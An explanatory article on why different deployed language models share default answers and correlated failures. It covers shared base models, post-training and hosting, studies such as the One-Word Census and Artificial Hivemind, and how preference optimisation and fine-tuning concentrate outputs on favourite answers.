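# Shared Defaults in Deployed AI Models: Common Fingerprints and Correlated Failures

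## What deployed models have in common

A large language model learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next, and companies then train it further to answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. Deployed models are the ones people use in products such as chatbots, phone assistants, coding tools and even toys. There are many more products than models trained from scratch, because training from scratch is expensive and most companies prefer to start from a model somebody else has made. Competing products can therefore share habits and sometimes faults. This matters to people who want to recognise machine-written text or work out where a product came from, and to anyone worried about many systems failing together.

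Assistants from different countries can share a base model, which is a model trained on a large general corpus that others adapt into products. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on top of DeepSeek-V3-Base, according to disclosures collected in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. Deep Cogito, a US company with its own chat site, announced "the best open-weight LLM by a US company" in *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025). It says in a footnote that it started from an openly licensed DeepSeek base model and did the later training in-house. The European Open Source AI Index, a catalogue of what model makers disclose, identifies that base as DeepSeek-V3-Base.

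The third assistant is Japanese, and the evidence for it is thinner. Rakuten (2025), the e-commerce group, unveiled Rakuten AI 3.0 as its own model, developed within a government-backed programme. On releasing it to the public, Rakuten (2026) credited "the best from the open source community" and its own bilingual data. Users then found the label "deepseek_v3" in the model's configuration file, as Coinlive reported, along with a size and settings that match DeepSeek's model. Strictly, this shows a shared design. Rakuten could have copied the design and trained everything inside it afresh, though that would have been a very expensive way to end up with a model the same size as DeepSeek's. (A similar question about origins came up over Composer 2, a model from the coding-tool company Cursor.)

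### The layers of a product

"Runs on the same model" can mean several things, because a product has layers, and companies can share one layer without sharing the next.

The bottom layer of a deployed model is its pretraining data, the text from which the base model learns. Companies gather this text separately, but much of it comes from the same public web. Only the maker of the base model chooses it, although Apple, for example, lets web publishers opt out. A company that adapts the model later may not know what the data contained. For Cogito's base model, the European Open Source AI Index found no documentation beyond a claim of 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) of Chinese and English. Models also pick up earlier models' habits from web text. In a passage reproduced by Stanford CRFM, DeepSeek states that it trained V3-Base only on plain web pages and e-books and added no synthetic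 text, but that it noticed some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models.

Pretraining produces the base weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model does with an input. Anyone with enough computing power can alter published weights, but only the owner, or customers who buy its tuning service, can alter unpublished ones. Brand names don't reliably show which models share base weights. The Japanese company Sakana AI built its Namazu model on Kimi K2.6, an open model from China's Moonshot AI. *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026) describes a smaller Namazu that the company built from the base version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. R1 and Cogito have different names but come from the same base model.

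Post-training then turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference optimisation often follows, pushing the model towards responses that people, or a model of their judgments, rate higher. Developers may also use other kinds of reinforcement learning. Whoever runs this training controls its data, but two companies can share data by buying from the same supplier or copying the same model's answers.

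Post-training can change a model a good deal. In Sakana AI's own tests, Namazu Small scored higher on average across 25 benchmarks than Nvidia's finished version of the same base model. But it improved little on questions that a model must answer from stored knowledge. These results come from one company testing its own product, which had also received some extra pretraining. Still, we would expect this pattern if later training changes a model's behavior more easily than its knowledge.

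The default persona is the character a model shows when nobody has told it to play another. It includes how formal the model is, how much it hedges, and what it declines to discuss. Post-training mostly determines this persona, so a company that post-trains someone else's model can keep the persona or change it. For example, Sakana AI tuned Kimi K2.6 to cut refusals it considered unnecessary on certain topics and to limit bias in the model's answers.

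A company that does no training at all still has the system prompt, the instructions that a product's operator places ahead of the user's message. These can give the model a name, a job and a list of forbidden subjects, and the operator can rewrite them in minutes. How far they reach is another matter. Futurism's *Toys With Emotions* describes two talking toys from different companies, FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma and a rabbit from Alilo. Both reportedly ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, when researchers at the consumer group PIRG tested them, and both strayed into sexual topics in a product for children. The shared model is an obvious suspect, but two careless system prompts could have produced the same lapses. Above the toy makers stands OpenAI, whose usage rules "apply to every developer using our API", as the company put it in a statement quoted in OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy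 groups warn against AI toys* (2025). (An API is the connection through which one company's software calls another's model.)

Many assistants also search for documents and add them to the prompt before answering. There are fewer search indexes than search brands. Eylenburg's *Overview of Search, AI/LLM and Maps Providers*, a personal website, lists Google, Bing and Brave as having their own indexes, and DuckDuckGo, Startpage and Yahoo as passing on results from other providers. An assistant's operator can switch providers and a provider can change its rankings, but whoever wrote a page has the most direct control over what the model reads.

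The last factor is hosting, meaning the computers that run the model. Deep Cogito lists six outside services that offer Cogito v2.1, so a customer can switch hosts and keep the same model. Hosts may compress the weights to fit cheaper hardware, which can leave test scores nearly unchanged. *RakutenAI 3.0 NVFP4*, by rakuten-junliu, reports that a compressed copy of Rakuten AI 3.0 scored 95.0% on a test of school mathematics, against 94.4% for the version it was made from, and 84.7% on a test of general knowledge, against 85.3%. Even when their scores match, the two copies may miss different questions.

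### Four sources of sameness

Given all these layers, two products can behave alike for quite different reasons.

Deployed models may have the same weights. The two toys do, if the reports are right, and so do the copies of Cogito v2.1 on its six hosts. The copies will not always give identical answers, since system prompts differ and most services add some randomness to the choice of words. But a flaw in the weights is present in every copy, and if the owner fixes it, every product that takes the update gets the fix.

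Deployed models may share a base model. R1 and Cogito both started from the weights of V3-Base and were then trained separately, so a flaw in V3-Base may survive in both, or later training may have removed it from one of them. Models can also inherit habits through distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs without copying any weights.

Apple's new Siri belongs somewhere in this group, since every account makes Gemini some kind of ancestor, but the accounts differ on how close the relation is. In January, Google (2026) and Apple announced that the next Apple models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". In June, Apple's Amar Subramanya described a narrower role for Gemini. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) quotes him as saying that Apple had trained the models on proprietary data and "refined" them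 "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", which MacRumors took to mean distillation. However, he was speaking of four models built for Apple's own chips, and a fifth, more capable model runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Apple writes that all its models "shared a common initial foundation" but does not say whose. Journalists have summarized this in nearly opposite ways. Lovejoy (2026), in *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*, treats Siri and Google's assistant as separate products that both use Gemini models, whereas AppleInsider's *Apple's new Foundation Models don't contain a drop of Gemini* says that Siri's users never touch any Google code, or even Google Search.

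Models can also converge without copying. Two companies that train from scratch on much the same web data, with similar methods and human raters who prefer similar answers, may well produce similar assistants. The boundary between convergence and ancestry is blurry. If DeepSeek's base model picked up phrases from OpenAI answers on the web, that was a sort of distillation, even if unintended.

Finally, products may share an input at the time of use. Two assistants with nothing else in common can retrieve the same inaccurate web page and repeat its false claim. The error may have nothing to do with their weights, and it disappears once someone corrects the page.

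Shared model behavior differs from a shared service outage. According to DuckDuckGo's *What AI chat models are available?*, one outside host, Tinfoil, runs both OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 31B for DuckDuckGo's chat service. If Tinfoil went down, both models would stop answering there, even though their weights differ. Cogito has six hosts, so it would stay available if one went down, but the other five would keep giving the same wrong answers. Users notice an outage at once and can switch to another service, but a wrong answer looks much like a right one, and checking it with a closely related model may only confirm it.

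### Defaults, tells and fingerprints

A model's default is its usual answer, style, character or refusal when the prompt doesn't ask for anything else. Defaults matter because most people never ask for anything else. Similarities between models are also easiest to see in their defaults, because a detailed prompt can make a single model sound many different ways.

A shared tell is a pattern common to many models, such as a stock phrase or a habitual way of closing a paragraph. It suggests that a machine wrote the text but not which machine. A fingerprint is a pattern in a model's outputs or weights that identifies a particular model or family. As more models share a pattern, it becomes more useful as a tell and less useful as a fingerprint. The "deepseek_v3" in Rakuten's configuration file is a label that Rakuten could have deleted without changing the model, so it is neither a tell nor a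 fingerprint.

### Correlation and conditional independence

Two models' errors are statistically independent if learning that one model erred doesn't change the probability that the other did. The probability that both err is then the product of their individual error rates. For example, if two people each roll a die and a six counts as an error, each errs one time in six. If the rolls are independent, both err one time in thirty-six (1/6 × 1/6).

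Now suppose that someone tosses a hidden coin before each round. On heads, both players get ordinary dice. On tails, both get loaded dice that show a six half the time. Over many rounds, each player errs one time in three, the average of 1/6 and 1/2. If the errors were independent, both players would err in 1/9 of rounds, or 4/36. They actually both err in 5/36 of rounds, the average of 1/36 and 1/4. The errors are correlated even though neither die affects the other. The correlation coefficient is 1/8, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the players always err together.

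The link disappears once the result of the coin toss is known. The double-error rate is 1/36 on heads and 1/4 on tails, and each is the product of the individual error rates, as independence requires. Statisticians call such errors conditionally independent, given the coin. With language models, anything that affects both models can play the role of the coin, most obviously the difficulty of the question. Even two models with no common history will both do worse on hard questions, so they will fail together at a higher rate than the product of their average error rates.

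Identical copies of a model are like two players who read the same die, and they err together in a third of rounds. Knowing how the coin landed no longer makes their errors independent, because on heads they err together in a sixth of rounds, compared with a thirty-sixth when each player has a separate die.

One widely used measure, from *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022), does not separate these cases. It divides the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the product of the separate failure rates. A result of 1 means that joint failures are as common as independence predicts. The players with the hidden coin score 1.25 and the players with one die score 3, so a score above 1 could come from a shared flaw or from hard cases. Errors are therefore correlated when they fall on the same cases, or take the same form, more often than a *stated* standard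 of independence predicts. Form matters because there are usually many ways to be wrong, so two models that give the same wrong date have more in common than two that only both miss the date.

### Where the worry came from

The worry about correlated failures is older than language models. A farmer who plants a single variety can lose the whole crop to one disease, and writers on computer security applied the comparison to networks in which every machine runs the same software and has the same vulnerability. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) extends the analogy to lending, where the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale had likened converging methods of credit assessment to a crop "vulnerable to one unanticipated bug".

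Formal work began with that 2021 paper, in which Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that two employers who adopt the same screening algorithm can end up with worse hires even when no disaster occurs. In this literature, monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model or near-identical ones, while polyculture means that they rely on different ones. Bommasani and colleagues extended "monoculture" to systems that only share components, such as training data, a definition that would include R1 and Cogito.

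The analogies explain why people started looking, but they are not evidence about AI. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn against being persuaded by "a quick analogy with agriculture", and Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper. A farmer can't fix a genetic weakness in wheat that is already growing, whereas the owner of a model can correct every copy it hosts. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination in hiring may be easier to find and remove when all the outcomes depend on one algorithm. Products that share a base model can also differ in every layer above it, while a field of clones is uniform.

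Whether a shared layer leads to shared failures therefore has to be tested. In tests by Bommasani and colleagues, sharing training data reliably made different systems fail the same people. Sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects, which surprised the researchers, and much depended on how they adapted it. Systems failed the same people more often when the researchers froze the shared model and trained only a small final layer than when they kept training the model itself. These image and language models were far smaller than today's, so the result may not carry over, but it suggests that Deep Cogito's in-house training could matter as much as its choice of DeepSeek.

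## Different models give the same default answers

Models converge on a default when they give the same answer to a request that many other answers would satisfy equally well. Agreement that Paris is the capital of France doesn't count, because accurate models ought to agree on it. Repetition within one model doesn't count either. If one model always answers "oak" when asked for a tree and another always answers "baobab", they haven't converged. Measuring convergence therefore requires asking many different models questions that have plenty of good answers.

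### The One-Word Census

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) sent 96 very short requests to 105 models from more than twenty labs. Almost all the requests followed the pattern "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Parikh planned to send each request to each model eight times, in separate conversations, with no system prompt and a standard amount of randomness in word choice (a temperature of 1.0). Parikh merged plurals and spelling variants and then counted identical answers, so nobody had to judge whether two answers were similar.

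"Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, "hammer" 95% for tools, "rose" 92% for flowers and "Sahara" 99% for deserts. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80%. The top answer's median share across categories was 58%. For virtues, the most common answer was "honesty", with only 23%.

One request told the model to pick a word, without naming a category. Of 816 answers, 372 (46%) were "serendipity". The second most common answer, "apple", appeared 44 times, and all the models together produced only 122 different words.

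When models don't give the most common answer, they mostly give the same second choice. "Mustard" made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, "Tesla" 95% of the inventors other than Edison, and "broccoli" 83% of the vegetables other than carrot.

Asking for one word could have produced these results, so Parikh repeated the requests without that limit and counted the first answer chosen in each reply. "Oak" still had a 95% share, while "rose" fell to 85%. Names of people were the exception. "Picasso" made up 59% of the one-word answers when the request was for a painter, but the most common answer in free replies was Vincent van Gogh, whose name is more than one word.

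### Scoring a model's conformity

To compare models, Parikh calculates how unexpected each model's answers are, given what all the other models answered. The "answer-choice surprisal" of an answer *a* is

s(a) = −log₂ [ (n + 1) / (N + V) ]

Here n is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of answers they gave in the category, and V is the number of distinct answers in the category, counting the model's own. The fraction is roughly the answer's share of the other models' answers. The logarithm converts this share into bits, and each extra bit means the answer is half as likely. Adding 1 to n keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer.

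Suppose a new model, outside the 105, has to pick a word. The table scores three possible answers against the 816 that Parikh collected.

| Answer | Times the other models gave it | Fraction | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| serendipity | 372 | 373/938 | 1.33 bits |
| lantern | 24 | 25/938 | 5.23 bits |
| a word no model gave | 0 | 1/939 | 9.9 bits |

If the new model answers "serendipity" seven times and "lantern" once, it averages 1.82 bits on this request. Its overall score is the average over all its answers in all categories.

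Scores ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 bits for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. About a third of Phi-4's answers were unique to it, and some of those were mistakes, such as naming "barometer" as a type of weather. By contrast, 27 of the 105 models never gave a unique answer. Heavily post-trained assistants from the big labs scored lowest, and models with light post-training or tuning for a particular persona scored highest.

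A model can score high because it has an unusual default or because its answers vary widely. When asked for a cheese, Claude Fable 5 said "gouda" in all eight runs, while the usual answer is "cheddar". WizardLM-2, a community model, scored 3.04 because its answers varied. When Parikh requested no randomness, its score fell to 0.94, the lowest of any model in that test, so its default was conventional. (Many services ignored this setting, including those for every Claude model, so the test is weak evidence about the models they ran.) Some of the conformity comes from how companies run their models. Switching off step-by-step reasoning in 25 models that allow it raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.10 bits.

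### Word frequency, small models and people

The frequency of words in training text mostly fails to explain models' favorite answers. Parikh compared the answers with a dictionary of word frequencies and found that the favorite had the highest word frequency of the answers given in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is more common than "carrot" in written English, yet it made up only 4 of 828 answers for vegetables, and "serendipity" ranks 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked. If models had drawn from the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the favorites would have averaged 12% of answers instead of 63%. Word frequency correlates modestly with how often models give an answer, so it may affect which words are candidates, but it doesn't explain why one answer is so much more common than the rest. Parikh's tests on partly trained models suggest that supervised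 fine-tuning is the training stage that moves models most towards the shared answers.

Small or badly made models don't explain the agreement either. The 87 models from major labs agreed slightly more than the whole group did, with 31 categories at 80% or more and "serendipity" at 49%. The other 18 models varied more, but they had the same favorite in 82 of the 96 categories.

The comparison with people matters most, since people also say "oak" when asked for a tree. Parikh used published norms from around 2004, in which American undergraduates listed examples of various categories, and took the first item on each list. In 18 of the 20 comparable categories, the models' answers were more concentrated than the students'. The top answer made up an average of 69% of responses for models and 36% for students. "Oak" was the first tree for 31% of students. Models also rarely give some answers that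 are common among people. "Orange" was the first fruit for 14% of students, but models said it only 3 times in 828.

Each student counts once in these norms, while each model answered up to eight times, so repetition could have inflated the gap. To check, Parikh gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with full student data. The gap widened, with 75% of models agreeing on the top answer compared with 34% of students.

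The one-vote count rules out repetition as the explanation, but other differences between the two groups remain. The 20 categories lean towards ones with an obvious favorite. Wording also matters. Models answered "diamond" 30% of the time when asked to name a gemstone, and 88% when asked for "a precious stone", the wording used in the norms. Parikh matched the norms' wording in the six categories where the original prompts differed, using an earlier panel of 44 models. The students were also a narrow group, and a broader one would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap.

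### Longer answers and the Artificial Hivemind

People rarely ask chatbots for one-word answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) studied longer answers to 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. It tested more than 70 models and focused on 25, each of which answered every request 50 times.

Exact matching doesn't work for comparing whole paragraphs, so the researchers used embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, while random pairs of answers scored 0.1 to 0.2. Some wording was identical even between models from different companies. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "sleek, without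 compromising" in a description of iPhone cases.

The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the 1,250 answers on a two-dimensional map and reported just two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, challenged both the map and the similarity scores. They object to the scores mainly because the random pairs used for comparison are answers to different requests, and any two sensible answers to the same request will look similar next to those, whoever wrote them. A fairer comparison uses answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one that likens time to a river and another that likens it to a thief. They found such pairs in the original data by grouping the embeddings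 and, separately, by having a language model label the ideas. The typical pair scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs passed 0.8, the level that was supposed to indicate convergence.

An effect remains after this correction, since 61% of pairs in the original study scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for different ideas. But those pairs are repeated answers from the same model, so strictly they are evidence that models repeat themselves. For different models, the scores range from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end is almost the same as the scores for different ideas. The embedding scores alone are rather weak evidence that different models share ideas.

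The metaphors themselves are better evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models and had a language model label what each one compared time to, without using embeddings. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, with some answers offering several metaphors. In 2,150 answers from 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues shared with them, the figures were 90.2% for rivers and 3.3% for weaving. One metaphor therefore dominates, followed by many rare ones, with no real second cluster. This corrects the original description but hardly makes the models look more varied. Each model gave 50 of the new answers, so the 604 that used a river must have come from at least 13 of the 15 models.

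Time was also a favorable topic for finding similar answers, since it was among the least varied of the twelve that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. A river is a very old human metaphor for time, so we can't tell how unusual the models are without human answers to the same request. The researchers ran a small pilot to collect some, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

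### A human comparison for longer answers

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 23 open models with answers by volunteers, taken from an existing collection. The comparison covered 390 requests, in 13 languages, with about three human answers to each. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, against 0.657 for answers from different people. Of the 253 possible pairs of models, 245 were more alike than the people were, and the other eight all involved tiny models that produced gibberish in some languages. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than the models' answers.

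This provides the missing comparison, but length may account for some of the gap between models and people, because the models' answers were about four times as long. Davey and colleagues showed that length doesn't explain the repetition within each model, but they didn't check this for the comparison between models. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) also found that models' answers on standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's, even after they controlled for the structure of the responses.

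Different models' answers seem to be alike mostly in content. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 25 measures and concluded that the models "say similar things in different words". For instance, models had distinctive ways of opening and closing an answer. Embeddings gave the highest similarity of the 25 measures, but they matched human judgments of meaning less well than a sentence-by-sentence comparison of answers.

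The choice of measure also affects whether models seem to be growing more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) used embeddings in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* and found that variety had fallen over three years of releases. Qiu and colleagues also found that embeddings moved 10% closer together between 2024 and 2026, but the models moved 10% further apart on their sentence-level measure. Parikh found no clear overall trend after separating small models from large ones. The evidence so far doesn't establish that models are converging further.

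Two of the original Hivemind claims hold up. Models' answers concentrate on a single metaphor, and they are somewhat more alike than people's answers. The claim that the answers form two clusters doesn't hold up, and a similarity score of 0.8 can't show that two answers share an idea. The dispute over embeddings doesn't affect Parikh's counts, which don't use them.

### Asking for variety

Jiang and colleagues found that one method of choosing words more randomly left most of the similarity in place, and concluded that the remedy must lie in training. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the failure of one method is little evidence about others, and tried five rewordings of the request. In one, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and in another, they asked it to avoid whatever metaphor most models would produce.

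All five increased variety as measured by embeddings. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labeling model could classify. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the share of answers that the labeling model couldn't classify roughly doubled. The researchers didn't test whether the new metaphors were any good. So prompting can weaken a shared default, but it isn't clear how many new ideas it brings in.

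### Is "oak" a failure?

If someone asks a model to name a tree and gives no other details, there is no reason to prefer "baobab" to "oak," which is correct and familiar. For a child learning English, "oak" may be the best answer. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) argues more generally that consistency is desirable in some tasks, such as solving a math problem, and that the kind of variety worth having depends on the task.

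Copying human habits isn't obviously the right goal either. When asked to name a country, 66% of the American students in Parikh's norms named the United States, while models named it twice in 820 answers. Few users outside the United States would want models to name it as often as the students did.

Still, typicality can't explain all of the agreement. "Serendipity", for example, isn't a typical word by any ordinary standard. Geurts (2015) reports an experiment by Mehta and colleagues in which 35% of people said "rose" when asked to name any flower, and 67% did when they were trying to match an unseen partner. Parikh's models said "rose" 92% of the time with no instruction to match anyone. The models agreed more than people who were trying to agree, though the comparison is loose because the groups and settings differ.

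Getting "oak" does no harm to a single user who asks once. Shared defaults become a problem when people need answers to differ, as when a class of students all ask for story ideas, or when one person consults three assistants hoping for three opinions. Asking for something different may not solve this. When Parikh asked the earlier panel of 44 models for an *unusual* fruit, the number of different answers rose from 4 to 12, but 44% of the answers were "durian" and 34% were "rambutan".

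## How training produces shared defaults

Many companies separately trained the models that agree on "oak" and "hammer", so the agreement must come from something their training has in common. Some of it exists before post-training starts. Parikh checked how four open base models ranked the six or so most popular answers in each category of the census. The base models ranked the overall favorite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. A base model's answers are still far more varied than a finished assistant's, but post-training can turn this shared tendency into near-certainty.

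### How preference training sharpens a favorite

Preference optimisation works with a reward, a score that estimates how highly people would rate an answer. A model that chased reward alone might drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. KL-regularised training looks for the probabilities p that maximise

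average reward − β × KL(p, p₀)

Here p₀ stands for the starting model's probabilities, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The best possible p has a simple form. At the optimum, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. That is only true if r(y) − β log[p(y)/p₀(y)] is the same for every answer y, where r(y) is the answer's reward. Rearranging and taking exponentials gives

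p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

An answer's probability after training is therefore proportional to its base probability times exp(reward/β). (The full derivation is in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026).)

The exponential turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one earns 0.1 more reward. The higher-reward answer ends up with 73% of the probability if β is 0.1, and 88% if β is 0.05. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that a slight majority among raters can become a strong preference in the model this way.

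Real training stops short of this optimum, so the formula describes what training pushes the model towards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that doesn't use a separate reward model, pushes towards the same optimum.

### Typicality bias

The formula leaves open which answers earn the higher reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favor familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They draw on psychological research showing that people tend to like things they have met before and can process easily. A base model's own probabilities are a convenient measure of familiarity, since the model learned them from a vast amount of human writing. Leaving out a noise term, Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

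r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p₀(y)

where r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum turns the bias into a power of the base probability, because exp(α log p₀/β) equals p₀ raised to the power α/β. The result is

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

If α is above zero, the exponent is above one, which widens the gaps between the probabilities. When several answers are equally good, as with trees or metaphors, the quality term is the same for all of them and cancels out, so the model favors the most familiar one.

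Take a question with four equally good answers and an exponent of four.

| Answer | Base probability | Fourth power | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.0256 | 84% |
| B, C and D (each) | 20% | 0.0016 | 5% |

Suppose two companies start from base models with these probabilities and train them separately. Before post-training, their models give the same answer 28% of the time (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²). Afterwards they agree 72% of the time, although neither company copied anything from the other.

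This depends on the two base models having the same favorite. If the second model instead starts with 40% on B and 20% on each of the others, the same sharpening cuts agreement from 24% to 9%, even though it makes each model more predictable. Parikh's result for base models is therefore very important to this explanation.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias itself using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model.

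The bias is probably real, but we can't tell from these figures how much training has sharpened any particular assistant's answers. An α of 0.6 would give an exponent of four if β were 0.2, but companies rarely publish β, and α changes with the scale of the ratings. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Finally, two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, so some of the apparent preference for familiar answers may be a reasonable preference for clear writing.

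Models now supply some of the ratings that people used to give, so the bias could reinforce itself if training also taught models to prefer predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this by having two families of 7-billion-parameter models judge pairs of short stories at each stage of training. When they asked which story was better, they estimated that no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one had grown by as much as one percentage point. With only ten writing prompts, they couldn't rule out growth of about five points on the pairs that differed most. Training did damage the judges in another way. When asked which text was more *creative*, one preferred a story's words in scrambled order to the story itself 87% of the time.

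Less likely answers should also survive sharpening, and they seem to. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several responses and the probability of each, instead of a single response. This raised variety in creative writing by 1.6 to 2.1 times and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity.

### Which stage matters most

The formula covers preference optimisation, but some of the narrowing happens earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Researchers disagree about how much. To find out, they need copies of a model saved after each training stage, which few developers publish.

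One such family is Olmo 3. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied three versions of its 7-billion-parameter model, all trained from the same base model. They collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and used embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

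| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety when it learned to imitate 2.3 million pieces of reasoning written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version went through the same three stages with a broader mix of data, and DPO reduced its variety much more. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data matter as well as the method. The comparison isn't clean, though, because Instruct began as a copy of the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost 62% of its variety, so Instruct's 38% loss is a partial recovery.

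Not all of this loss is bad, because base models give many wrong answers and removing those reduces variety. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on one set of programming tasks and 83% remained on a test of following instructions. In creative writing, a model judge preferred stories from the finished Think and Instruct models to the base model's more than 97% of the time, though their variety had fallen by 63%. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety in that task but won only about half its comparisons.

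Parikh measured agreement between models rather than variety within one. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, the share of answers matching the census favorite rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after supervised fine-tuning. It changed little after that, to 58% after DPO and 57% after reinforcement learning. In Tülu 3, another open family, the two later stages moved the model slightly away from the common answers. Some of the first jump reflects the base model learning to answer questions at all. When Parikh compared only the rankings of popular answers, fine-tuning didn't raise the share of categories in which the favorite came first, though it did put more probability on that favorite in the larger Olmo model.

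In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) blames preference optimisation instead. Liu sampled ten answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and measured the share of questions on which all ten had essentially the same meaning. For the Zephyr family, the share was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. But it was only 0.5% for Tülu 3 after DPO and reinforcement learning, so the effect depends heavily on the training recipe.

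These results are easier to reconcile than they look because Liu's method counts only complete agreement. If fine-tuning cut a model's answers from eight ideas to two and DPO then cut them to one, Liu's method would show the whole collapse happening during DPO, while a measure of average variety would show most of it happening during fine-tuning.

Nik Khah and Bahreini also measured how well an unrelated base model could predict each family's stories. Supervised fine-tuning made the stories more predictable, lowering surprise per token by 9% for the OLMo-2 family and 25% for Zephyr. DPO brought no further gain for the unrelated model, but each family's own finished model could predict the stories even better after DPO. In these two families, supervised fine-tuning seems to teach a style that many models share, while DPO adds habits particular to the family. If that holds more widely, shared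 tells come more from supervised fine-tuning, and fingerprints come more from DPO.

Neither stage necessarily makes a model's outputs less varied. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* reports that preference training did not collapse the kinds of variety that matter for each task, and sometimes increased them. But that experiment started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through post-training and may have had less variety to lose.

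The evidence on supervised fine-tuning is more direct. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small models on people's answers to opinion surveys and on human solutions to programming problems. They measured the chance that two answers to the same prompt match (the 28% and 72% in the example above), or a similar score for code. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models gave matching survey answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. On the programming problems, the models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level, so some were more varied than people. With enough human data, the models moved towards the human level from both directions.

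A fine-tuned model therefore also learns from how varied its examples are. Training on examples from thousands of people can preserve or even widen the variety of its outputs, while training on examples from two other models tends to reproduce those models' habits.

Some defaults can be traced to particular training examples. When asked to pick a word, the Olmo 3.1 base model never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After supervised fine-tuning, it was the most common answer, at 14%, so fine-tuning probably didn't just sharpen an existing favorite. Parikh found the word in only 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but in the examples that taught the model to use software tools, an artificial random-word generator returned it more often than any other word. This suggests that those examples caused the default, but nobody has confirmed it by retraining the model without them. *Character-Name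 Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

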